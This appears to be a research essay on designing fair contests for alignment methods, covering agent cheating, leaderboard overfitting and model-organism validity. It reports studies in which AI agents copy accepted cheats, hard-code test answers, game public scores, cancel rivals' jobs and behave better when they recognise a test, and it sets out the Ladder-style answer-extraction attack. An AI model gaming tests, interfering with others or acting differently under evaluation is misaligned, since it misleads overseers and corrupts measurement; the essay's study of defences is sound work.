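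Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work was labelled as accepted or rejected. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% over the same period. Warnings were much less effective if the cheat had already been labelled as accepted in the record, in which case 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

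The habit sometimes carried over to a new problem. When the same conversation continued to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The smaller gap supports the August study's precaution of starting every new attempt in a fresh session, although its agents could still read one another's methods on the forum.

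These rates may not apply to every contest. Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, whereas an alignment task usually offers some honest way to improve. Most of the agents also ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an organiser can't assume that any one company's agents will be honest.

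### Is the ranking to blame, or the score?

Agents also game scores when they have no rivals. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 coding agents 34 machine learning tasks and left the answers to a public test in the workspace. A simulated user kept asking for a higher score, but there was no leaderboard. Agents used the answers as a shortcut in 403 of 1,326 runs. In a smaller experiment, changing the user's tone from mild encouragement to strong pressure moved the first exploit from about the twentieth round to the fourth.

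In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcut in the data. In one task, records from the same source, such as a single user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up that source's earlier results instead of learning a rule that would work for new sources. Seven agents, each working alone, gamed the score in 57.1% of runs across three such tasks. Most of the tricks in the two Anthropic studies would have raised a private score just as well as a public one.

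A ranking adds a reason to hold rivals back, which a private score doesn't. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, isolated this by pairing two agents that were each preparing a software release and varying how they were rewarded:

reward = (1 − λ) × own score + λ × (50 + (own score − rival's score) / 2)

Only the agent's own result counts when λ is 0, and only its lead over the rival counts when λ is 1. In the second case, the agent gains as much from lowering the rival's score as from raising its own by the same amount. Each agent was technically able to cancel its rival's jobs, although its instructions assigned it only its own release.

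When Kanchi listed interference among the available actions without describing its effect, three models interfered in 29 of 156 episodes under the relative reward and in none of 156 under the independent one. When the list also stated the effect, the counts rose to 118 and nine. No model interfered when the action was not on the list. In a separate test with 100 episodes, two newer Claude models never interfered. A contest between two agents creates a stronger incentive to interfere than a leaderboard with fifty entrants, where damaging one rival gains little. Still, the experiment gives organisers a good reason to keep entrants out of one another's files and computing jobs.

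The other effect of a ranking comes from a rule that organisers can change. If the board shows each entrant's best score, extra attempts can still help an entrant whose method has stopped improving. The Arcadia agent blamed this rule, but it was answering a hypothetical question about itself, which is weak evidence of what it would have done. Vaid's results concern a different feature, the shared record of accepted work. An organiser could publish a ranking while keeping the entries private until the contest ends.

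No published experiment appears to have given the same agents the same task with and without a ranking and counted how often they cheated. Chen and colleagues came close when they removed the forum and leaderboard from one sycophancy run, but compared only the scores.

### Rules and reviewers

Telling agents not to cheat is the easiest remedy, but its effect varies widely. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule against shortcuts, including the kinds they had planted, gaming fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed the score slightly more often. Asking agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it made no difference. Chen, Lau and colleagues explicitly banned using the public answers, which cut exploitation from 100% to 8.3%, but that was one run out of only 12.

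Agents also differ greatly in how often they cheat. In *CheatBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. Explicit instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The organiser of an open contest therefore has to plan for the agents that cheat most.

The August study enforced its rules before scoring. The system froze each agent's description of its method so that the agent couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing the result. One automated monitor checked the code for banned data, and another rejected code that differed materially from the description. The evaluator then scored only the exact code that had passed. These checks are a good defence against copied benchmark material. None of the attempts to imitate a benchmark's format reached a top three.

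However, a code reviewer can't stop a lucky re-run, because the code is the same and breaks no rule on its own. The reviewer may also miss a shortcut the organiser never thought of, such as counting the most common answers. People can't easily make up for this by reading everything themselves. The Arcadia researchers found that their agents described their work in increasingly incomprehensible language as a run went on. The same difficulty arises in human contests now that many entrants use AI agents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that agents in the company's public coding competition created new problems for reviewing submissions, crediting work and scoring.

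Vaid's experiments suggest that the organiser should mark an entry as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, because an early acceptance encourages copying and weakens later warnings. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record may also help, though Vaid leaves that to future research.

### Repeated scoring and unseen datasets

Repeated scoring reduces the effect of luck. After the contest, the organiser retrains the leading methods with fresh random seeds and ranks them by their average scores. A method that led because of one lucky run will usually fall back. Averaging three independent runs reduces random variation to about 58% of that in a single run. Chen and colleagues trained each human researcher's idea with three seeds. If they had scored the agents' entries the same way, agents would have gained much less from re-running a method, but scoring would have required roughly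 three times as much training. An organiser can limit the extra training by repeating only the top few entries. OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on its competition's leaderboard of record-breaking results.

The rule has to change slightly when the judge is noisy. If an agent resubmits identical text, the scorer can average the new score with the old ones instead of letting the agent keep the highest. In Arcadia's third run, this would have removed most of the reward for resubmitting until a generous score came up. An agent could get round this with trivial edits, so the organiser would also have to treat near-duplicates as the same entry.

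Repetition doesn't expose a shortcut in the data, because the shortcut works equally well every time. To expose it, the organiser needs a final test on data where the shortcut fails. Prasad and colleagues built such a test into BAITBENCH. On the two tasks with numerical predictions, every run that their judges labelled as gamed did worse on the hidden data than on the public test, usually by a wide margin. The judges had seen the hidden results, so the drop doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show how large the false gains were.

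Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found the same problem in a real product. They asked two coding agents to identify which verses of the Quran appeared in imperfect transcripts of people reciting them. With a single visible test set, the error of OpenAI's Codex was about a tenth of that of Anthropic's Claude Code, largely because Codex wrote the answers to individual test items into its program. Codex did this in all three of its runs, and Claude Code did it in none.

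The researchers then added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation disappeared, but it is unclear which of the four changes stopped it. On the hidden recordings, Codex was slightly better than Claude Code at finding and separating the verses, but failed to reject a recording that it should have rejected. The hidden test therefore exposed the cheating and also revealed a good method behind the memorised answers.

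A final test can miss a shortcut if it resembles the original test too closely. In the April study, some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on the part of the test drawn from other sources or harder problems. The most common answer to a hard mathematics problem may still be the right one, so using harder problems doesn't by itself remove the shortcut. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using several domains during the search and new datasets afterwards. An organiser who can't predict the next shortcut can still choose final tests from unrelated sources, so that one shortcut is less likely to work on all of them.

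## Do the test instances have to be secret, and can they be kept so?

A final test on unfamiliar data exposes a shortcut only if competitors couldn't prepare for that data. They can prepare by seeing the test instances in advance or by working out the answers from their scores. Keeping the instances secret prevents only the first. Even a secret test can become less reliable over time, because each published score gives competitors a little information about the answers.

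### How scores give the answers away

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this can go with an attack that needs no skill. The attack could be used against a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, such as whether each of 1,000 models contains a trojan, if a referee reports the accuracy of every submission.

1. Submit random answers. They will usually score between 48% and 52%.
2. If a set of answers scores below 50%, flip every answer in it, so that 49% becomes 51%.
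3. After many submissions, take a majority vote on each item.

After the flipping, an average set is right on about 51.3% of the items. The errors are random and tend to cancel out in the vote, while the small advantage adds up. For k submissions on n items, with k well below n, the result is roughly

accuracy ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

The vote reaches about 60% accuracy after 100 submissions and 69% after 400. The competitor has learned nothing about trojans, and the same method would be right half the time on new models. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring guesses instead of flipping them, so it needs about twice as many submissions to reach the same accuracy.

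By luck alone, the best of 400 random guesses would score only about 55%, so most of the false gain comes from combining information from the scores. The agents in Anthropic's April study extracted answers more directly, by changing one prediction at a time.

Hiding the items doesn't stop the attack. A competitor can submit many programs that each derive an arbitrary but fixed answer from the text of each item, then combine the ones that scored well, without ever reading the test. Honest researchers can do something similar unintentionally. Someone who tries 400 small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score will keep some that help only on these items.

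### Telling competitors less

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, relies on the fact that a leaderboard only has to show each competitor's best result. The referee publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise the referee repeats the old score. Most random guesses would then get the same reply, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones to flip.

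The Ladder guarantees that the published score stays close to the true performance of the best entry so far, however a competitor uses the feedback. If an entry must beat the previous best by one percentage point to change the published score, the score can improve only about 100 times. This limits how many sequences of feedback a competitor could see, and therefore how closely an entry can fit the test. With k submissions and n test instances, the possible error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas under ordinary scoring it grows with the square root of k/n.

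Blum and Hardt ran their attack against a test with 4,000 labels. Ordinary scoring produced a badly inflated result, but the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would explain. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The Ladder ranked them almost as Kaggle had, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant, so honest competitors would have lost very little.

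The Ladder works less well when one competitor has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a laboratory entered nine agents separately, the Ladder would need about nine times as much data, so an organiser should count a team of agents as one competitor. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes another attack, designed to distinguish its own leaderboard algorithm from earlier ones.

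A researcher may want an accurate score for every idea, which the Ladder doesn't provide. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this purpose in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Researchers have a public training set, and the referee has a secret holdout set from the same source.

1. The referee scores an idea on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the referee returns the training score. The researcher learns only that the two are close.
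3. If they differ by more, the referee returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the referee stops answering.

The referee also adds noise to the threshold, so no single test item affects the replies much. With high probability, every answer then stays within a chosen error until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, while the number of ideas that overfit can grow roughly with the square of that size. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) presents the method as an alternative to making researchers register every analysis in advance, which he considers too restrictive for most modern work.

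Both guarantees hold against any competitor, however cunning, so they require far more data than an alignment suite is likely to have. With 1,000 items and 400 submissions, the Ladder's formula gives an error bound of about 34 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that to five points would take more than 300,000 items. The theorem for the reusable holdout requires over a million items to answer 400 questions to within ten points, even with a budget of one. Both methods are still useful because they limit what competitors can learn, but neither can guarantee that scores on a small suite are accurate.

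Alignment suites also tend to measure several things, such as safety on different benchmarks, general ability and refusals. An entry that isn't the best overall may be the best for someone who cares mainly about refusals, so many more entries set some kind of record and receive new feedback. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this extra feedback can remove most of the Ladder's advantage with surprisingly few criteria.

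Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. In one version, the referee revealed the detailed scores of any entry that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every criterion. In 95% of trials, the attacker then took first place on the reused test but not on fresh data. When the referee revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development would run into the problem. An organiser can reduce the risk with little effort by giving competitors only an overall result during the contest and publishing the breakdown afterwards.

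### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers have reused some tests for years, and the damage has been much smaller than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two of the most heavily used tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by closely following the original procedures. They then tested existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). *Datasets* equates the loss to about five years of progress.

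But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on an old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since their makers had seen the most results. Recht and his colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found much the same. Kaggle splits its hidden data as Netflix did, so a large drop from the running score to the final one would suggest overfitting. In competitions scored by accuracy, any overfitting by the top entries was typically less than one percentage point.

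The exceptions matter more for alignment. One competition used only 90 items for its running leaderboard. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Alignment suites look more like these exceptions than like ImageNet, since AuditBench covers only 14 behaviours and one TrojAI round had just 12 test models.

Researchers' habits may explain part of the good record. *Datasets* suggests that people mostly publish, and build on, clear improvements over the previous best, as they would under a Ladder. The type of question also matters. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) proves that attacks gain less when each item has more possible answers. A contest to tell clean models from trojaned ones has only two classes, so it gets less of this protection than ImageNet, which has 1,000.

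### Agents that submit hundreds of times

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether the good record extends to automated researchers. They had Claude Opus agents improve models on eight datasets, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw their scores on a reused test set but not the test data. Scores on fresh data closely followed the reported scores on all eight datasets.

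The agents did equally well when the referee told them only whether each model had beaten the previous best. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, this one-bit version of the Ladder also gave useful guarantees on the five classification tasks, with 95% margins of error of about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. These margins were much smaller than the worst-case figures for a 1,000-item test because the test sets had at least 5,000 items and the agents could make few submissions.

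The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the test data, told them to maximise the score at all costs, and made some of the tasks easier to memorise. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the reported result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They gave a new agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy of at most 128 tokens, and asked it to reproduce the result. It failed for all 38 overfitted models and for only six of the other 64. An alignment contest could use the same check on its leading entries, since an agent should be able to reproduce a method that works from a short description. The check would be less reliable for a good method that takes many words to explain.

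Agents overfit small tests much more easily. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to look for a way to predict a model's full benchmark score from 32 of the 107 tasks. Over 34 attempts, its error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but its error on a seventh model that it never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Since 34 attempts were enough to overfit six cases, while several hundred caused little overfitting on tests with thousands, the number of independent cases seems to matter more than the number of submissions, at least within this range.

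*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a stricter rule for agents that improve their own work over many rounds. REUSE tells the agent only which change was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search continues. In the paper's experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes a round to a program that classifies types of forest. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing rules were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted no false improvements.

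REUSE compares two versions by counting how often the new one wins on the items where they disagree. Suppose the agent proposes one change a round, the versions disagree on 200 items, and the organiser allows a 5% chance of accepting any false improvement. In the first round, the new version must win about 118 of the 200. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it must win about 150.

This rule would be too strict for many alignment suites. With 12 test models, as in the TrojAI round, a change proposed in round ten after one earlier success couldn't pass even if the new version won on all 12. The stricter rule also made little difference to the result of the search, since the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. REUSE would therefore be most useful where someone needs to know which change worked, such as when assigning credit on a leaderboard.

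### Why alignment instances are hard to hide

In most machine learning contests, a test instance is an image or a question. In an auditing contest, it is a whole model. Some auditing tools, such as sparse autoencoders, work on the model's internal activity, which a chat window doesn't expose, so the organiser must either hand over the weights or run the tool for the competitor.

A competitor who is given the weights still has to find the flaw, but can study the model by hand for months, and anyone who finds the answer can pass it on. The weights may also contain traces of how the organiser planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simple interpretability techniques can recover the training material of some models trained on synthetic documents. A model is therefore a reliable test for only one round once it has left the referee's computers.

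AuditBench is public by design. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the software that produced them, and described all 14 behaviours in their paper. This has helped other groups, but it would make the suite unsuitable as a final test. The scorer accepts ten guesses, so an agent that listed any ten of the 14 published behaviours would succeed about 71% of the time without examining a model, whereas the best real tool succeeded in 58% of runs.

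An agent could do this without deliberately cheating. Every target model is named PRISM-4 in its system prompt, and that name appears in the paper. An investigator whose training data included the paper could recognise the name and recall the list.

This is a form of contamination, the presence of test material or answers in a competitor's training data. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains why it has become a problem. Anyone could download the old image tests, yet the rankings held up. Language models, however, are trained on huge numbers of web pages, so evaluators don't know what test material the training data included, and a worse model may win because it was better prepared for the test. The essay recommends fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

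That remedy works for ranking models but not for comparing auditing tools. An organiser can give every competitor the same investigator agent, but if the agent already knows the answers, it will succeed with any tool and the differences between the tools will disappear. Limiting feedback doesn't help either, because the agent learned the answers before the contest began. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study and suggest using datasets newer than the agent's training data.

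Contamination may also have affected Anthropic's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The study hid the test questions from its agents, but it relied mainly on public benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 may have been trained on some of those questions. This would help an agent only if it used what it remembered, for example by writing training examples that resembled the test. If the hidden benchmarks were also public, they are a weaker check than they appear.

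Newer models are also better at recognising that a conversation is a test, even when they have never seen the particular question. Secrecy can't prevent this, because they can recognise a test by its style. A model may treat an obviously invented company or a password that is too easy to find as a sign of an evaluation, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A training method that taught a model to be honest only in such settings would get an excellent score on any number of secret questions written in the same style.

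To detect this, an organiser can put the same temptation in both an artificial scenario and one closely based on real use. If the model behaves well only in the artificial one, the score is misleading. Making scenarios more realistic may therefore improve a test of training methods more than hiding them more carefully would.

### What secrecy costs

A mistake in a secret test can survive for a long time, because only the holder can look for it. Kane and colleagues screened the smaller AuditBench models and found that some barely showed their flaws, which they could do only because the models were public. Roelofs and colleagues noticed an unusual gap between the two sets of scores in one Kaggle contest, and the organisers confirmed that they had not divided the data at random. Outsiders could catch this problem because Kaggle releases the final scores after each contest.

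Secrecy also makes results hard to reproduce. An organiser can publish the procedure for making the test but keep the instances secret, so that others can build a similar test. In the ImageNet study, even a careful copy lowered accuracy by more than ten percent, though the ranking barely changed. Outsiders could therefore check whether one method beats another, but they couldn't confirm that a tool finds 58% of flaws. If the second test were small, chance could change the ranking too.

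Everyone must also trust the holder of the secret test instances not to leak them, favour an ally or tune its own method on them. A laboratory that holds the instances and also competes has a conflict of interest, even if it behaves well.

### Arrangements for keeping a test fresh

The simplest arrangement is a public practice set and a private final test set. In the photo contest that Blum and Hardt studied, Kaggle used 3,600 images for the running leaderboard and kept 8,400 for the final ranking. AuditBench could serve as the practice set for an auditing contest, since its answers are already public. The final set would need new behaviours as well as new models, or competitors could guess from AuditBench's list. A private final set protects the choice of winner, but the running leaderboard can still mislead people during the contest.

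A referee can keep the weights secret, even when submitted tools need to read them, by running the code on its own machines, as NIST did for TrojAI. This is harder with auditing agents. AuditBench's investigator runs on a commercial Claude model, so it wouldn't work on a computer without an outside connection. The referee could substitute an open model, which might investigate less well, or allow a connection to one AI company, whose servers would then receive the test material. The referee would also have to limit what the submitted code sends back, because code with full access to a secret model could copy what it finds into an error log.

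Using new test instances each round offers the best protection against both repeated scoring and contamination, provided that the organiser makes them after the competitors' models have finished training. They needn't be very expensive, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted each flaw by training only a small set of added weights, and an organiser could use their published method to plant secret behaviours. Competitors might then learn to recognise the method instead of the flaw, which is a reason to vary the method between rounds.

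Changing the test instances makes progress harder to measure, as TrojAI's organisers found. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds if organisers choose each new set specifically to defeat the current leaders. They can avoid this by drawing every round from the same broad range of flaws.

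The organiser could keep a few models secret for several rounds, so that scores remain comparable between rounds, and tell competitors only their combined result on them. It could publish the other models when each round closes. Outsiders could then look for faults in the test while there was still time to correct the ranking, and the next round's competitors would have more models to practise on.

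## Does a higher score mean a better alignment method?

Keeping test instances secret stops competitors from preparing for them, but the resulting ranking can still be misleading. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A suite for alignment methods has to rank them in an order that holds outside the suite. It doesn't have to predict exact scores on real models, since its users mainly want to know which method to choose.

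*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) gives an example of a ranking that fails this requirement. An attacker plants a backdoor in a model by changing the labels of some training examples, and an audit tries to find those examples so the developer can remove them and retrain. Confident Learning, an established audit, narrowly beat the paper's own method on a standard detection score, with an AUC of 0.959 against 0.951, but it retrieved only about half as many of the poisoned examples. A developer who chose it for its higher AUC would have been left with much more of the attack after retraining (67.3 against 25.7 on the paper's measure, where lower is better).

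Retraining gave a direct check on that ranking. Alignment researchers rarely get one, because nobody has a large collection of models whose natural flaws are already understood. They instead have to look for reasons a ranking might fail, and the most obvious is that planted flaws may differ from natural ones.

### When the recipe decides the ranking

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, show that the same tool can rank first or last depending on how researchers built the test models. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, a model reads ten facts about a car, such as its price and brand, and recommends whether to buy it, but the hidden rule uses only one to four of those facts. A language model acting as the investigator sees ten of the decisions and the output of one tool, then guesses the rule. Another language model applies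 the guessed rule to 90 more cases, and the score is the share of the tested model's decisions it predicts correctly.

The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their decisions accurately, a third to give no explanation, and a third to cite facts unrelated to the real rule.

| What the investigator had | Accurate explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
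| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling ("yes, because...") | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Prefilling, which makes the model complete a sentence giving its reason, was the best tool on models with accurate explanations but worse than no tool on models with misleading ones. Relevance patching, which estimates from the model's internals how much each fact contributed to its decision, did about equally well on all three groups. An organiser who had built only models with accurate explanations would have concluded that auditors can simply ask a model for its reasons, which would be bad advice when explanations are misleading.

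Some improvements did carry over to other settings. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours improving an investigator on the car-buying models that gave no explanations. The final investigator scored 82.7% on those models, against 80.7% for relevance patching. It also led by 1.4 points on other scenarios and by 0.8 points on models with misleading explanations. These leads are within the margin of error, but they all favor the investigator.

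AuditBench's scores also varied with the training recipe, but this may be because some of its models showed their flaws more strongly than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 models from two open models with about a billion parameters each, giving each one a harmless quirk: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often.

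Most of the recipes added the quirk to a finished model. Some used example conversations or synthetic documents, and others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. In the most realistic recipe, the researchers rebuilt part of a model's original training and worked the quirk into the data. They also made 96 "student" models through distillation, which trains fresh models to imitate the outputs of quirky ones.

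Activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students of those models. With the most realistic recipe, they identified it 10.8% of the time. Luck in training probably doesn't explain the gap, since shuffling the order of the training data made little difference when the researchers tried it on the cake quirk. Adding unrelated data to the training didn't reliably make the test harder. It lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and barely changed it in the other four.

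Szablewski and colleagues compared recipes more than tools. A recipe can change the ranking of tools only if it hurts some tools more than others, and they found signs of this. On the Italian food models, an activation oracle that could compare the quirky model with the original got very different scores from one recipe to another, while an oracle without the original scored about the same on all of them. How much an auditor gains from having the original model therefore depends on the recipe.

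An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose tool A finds 70% of flaws in models trained on conversations and 10% in distilled models, while tool B finds 40% and 25%. If the suite has three conversation-trained models for every distilled one, A wins 55% to 36%. With the proportions reversed, B wins 29% to 25%. Both results are accurate, and to choose between them, we need to know which kind of model is more like those with natural flaws. We can't learn that from the Lottery models, because they are small and their quirks are harmless.

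### Damaged models and leaked answers

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that researchers should check a test model against three criteria:

- it shows the planted behaviour when it should, and not otherwise
- it keeps the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from
- its written reasoning and internal activity look natural, without obvious traces of the planting.

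To test whether reasoning looks natural, they give a language model samples of mathematical reasoning from the original model and the altered one, then ask it which of the two wrote a new sample. If the judge can only guess, it will be right half the time. The score is

naturalness = 2 × (1 − judge's accuracy)

with a maximum of 1. They applied these checks to 80 of the Pando models, all from the group that gave no explanations. The models had kept 85.7% of the original's chat quality, but their reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness. The judge could identify them about 77% of the time, even though mathematics has nothing to do with buying cars.

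Wang, Bau and Wallace then retrained all 80 models with DPO, so that each followed its old rule at least 95% of the time. Chat quality rose to about 94% of the original's, and the judge's accuracy fell to about 55%. They ran nine investigators on both versions of the models. One of them, the logit lens, translates a model's internal activity into the words it most resembles. It improved most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality, so the damage may have made it look worse than it is. But this link is only a correlation, and the researchers found no equally robust one for the other investigators. More natural reasoning didn't explain the logit lens's improvement.

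False correlations are easy to find in this kind of data. Among the 80 original models, nearly every investigator did better on models with better-preserved abilities. This included the investigator that saw only ten decisions and never interacted with the model, so the model's chat quality can't have helped it. The pattern probably arose because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage during training. The correlations disappeared once the researchers accounted for how simple each rule was. Comparing two versions of a model with the same rule avoids this problem.

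For their third set, which was meant to be more realistic, they gave medical question-answering models biases about a patient's sex, age or race, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of the models. A tool revealed more about the bias in race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in sex-biased models with better chat quality. Of 60 correlations between a validation score and the auditor's success, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The three criteria are sensible for rejecting broken test models, but they don't yet predict which models will be hard to audit.

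Some test models also reveal the hidden flaw that a method is supposed to find. In Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, researchers sampled 18,584 outputs from the smaller AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. In 15.2% of the outputs, the model mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional laboratory behind it. The researchers judged 41% of a sample of these mentions to be complete non sequiturs, and in about half of those the model also described its hidden flaw as a documented fact. That suggests about 3% of all outputs revealed the flaw for no reason.

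The team also reported broken reasoning in these models. One of AuditBench's makers replied that they had trained the models without reasoning, and that their main results came from the larger Llama models. Another commenter thought the evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the flaws were too obvious for a difficult audit.

A group of independent researchers reported building a tool to exploit such leaks. It has the model complete many fragments of text, then selects the completions to which the model assigns a much higher probability than an unaltered model does. They reported that an auditor using this tool found the flaw in 73% of AuditBench runs on average, more than with any other tool tested. They also warned that future deceptive models wouldn't leak like this. A tool could therefore top a leaderboard because of a fault in the test models, even if nobody cheated.

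Leaks are one sign of a wider problem. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuned test models often contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, while leading commercial models rarely do.

Researchers can repair some of the damage cheaply. Wang, Bau and Wallace blend the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

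For one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 kept the bias about as strong while moving the model's other abilities back towards the original's. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the model to be useful. Blending can't supply an ability that the original lacked, though. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents models trained to perform badly on hard software vulnerabilities but still describe them accurately. None fully managed to describe them accurately, partly because the original model couldn't reliably find those vulnerabilities either.

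### Scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become better at almost everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened. They gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score by combining its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighted so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on general ability, which would be 1 if the two orders were the same and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

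| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
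| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A company could improve its score on the top three just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when developers present such gains as progress in safety. They also found that the more capable models were more sycophantic, which is a reason not to assume that every safety problem shrinks as models improve.

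Those models are now old, and there has been little comparable work since. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety on its tests of whether models tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative suggestion that scores on tests of moral knowledge follow general ability more closely than scores on tests of what models tend to do. However, a low correlation isn't evidence that a test is good, because scores assigned at random would have a low correlation too.

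All of these figures compare different models, while a contest between methods can hold the model fixed. Ren and colleagues give an example in which this makes a large difference. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches what happens, by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but always claims 80% confidence, and model B is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%.

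A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.10

B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

B's confidence is perfectly accurate, yet A gets a much better score because it answers more questions correctly. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the correlation between Brier scores and plain accuracy was 0.955, so the measure is misleading for ranking models. But it is fair for ranking methods that adjust model A's confidence without changing its answers, because the better adjustment gets the better score.

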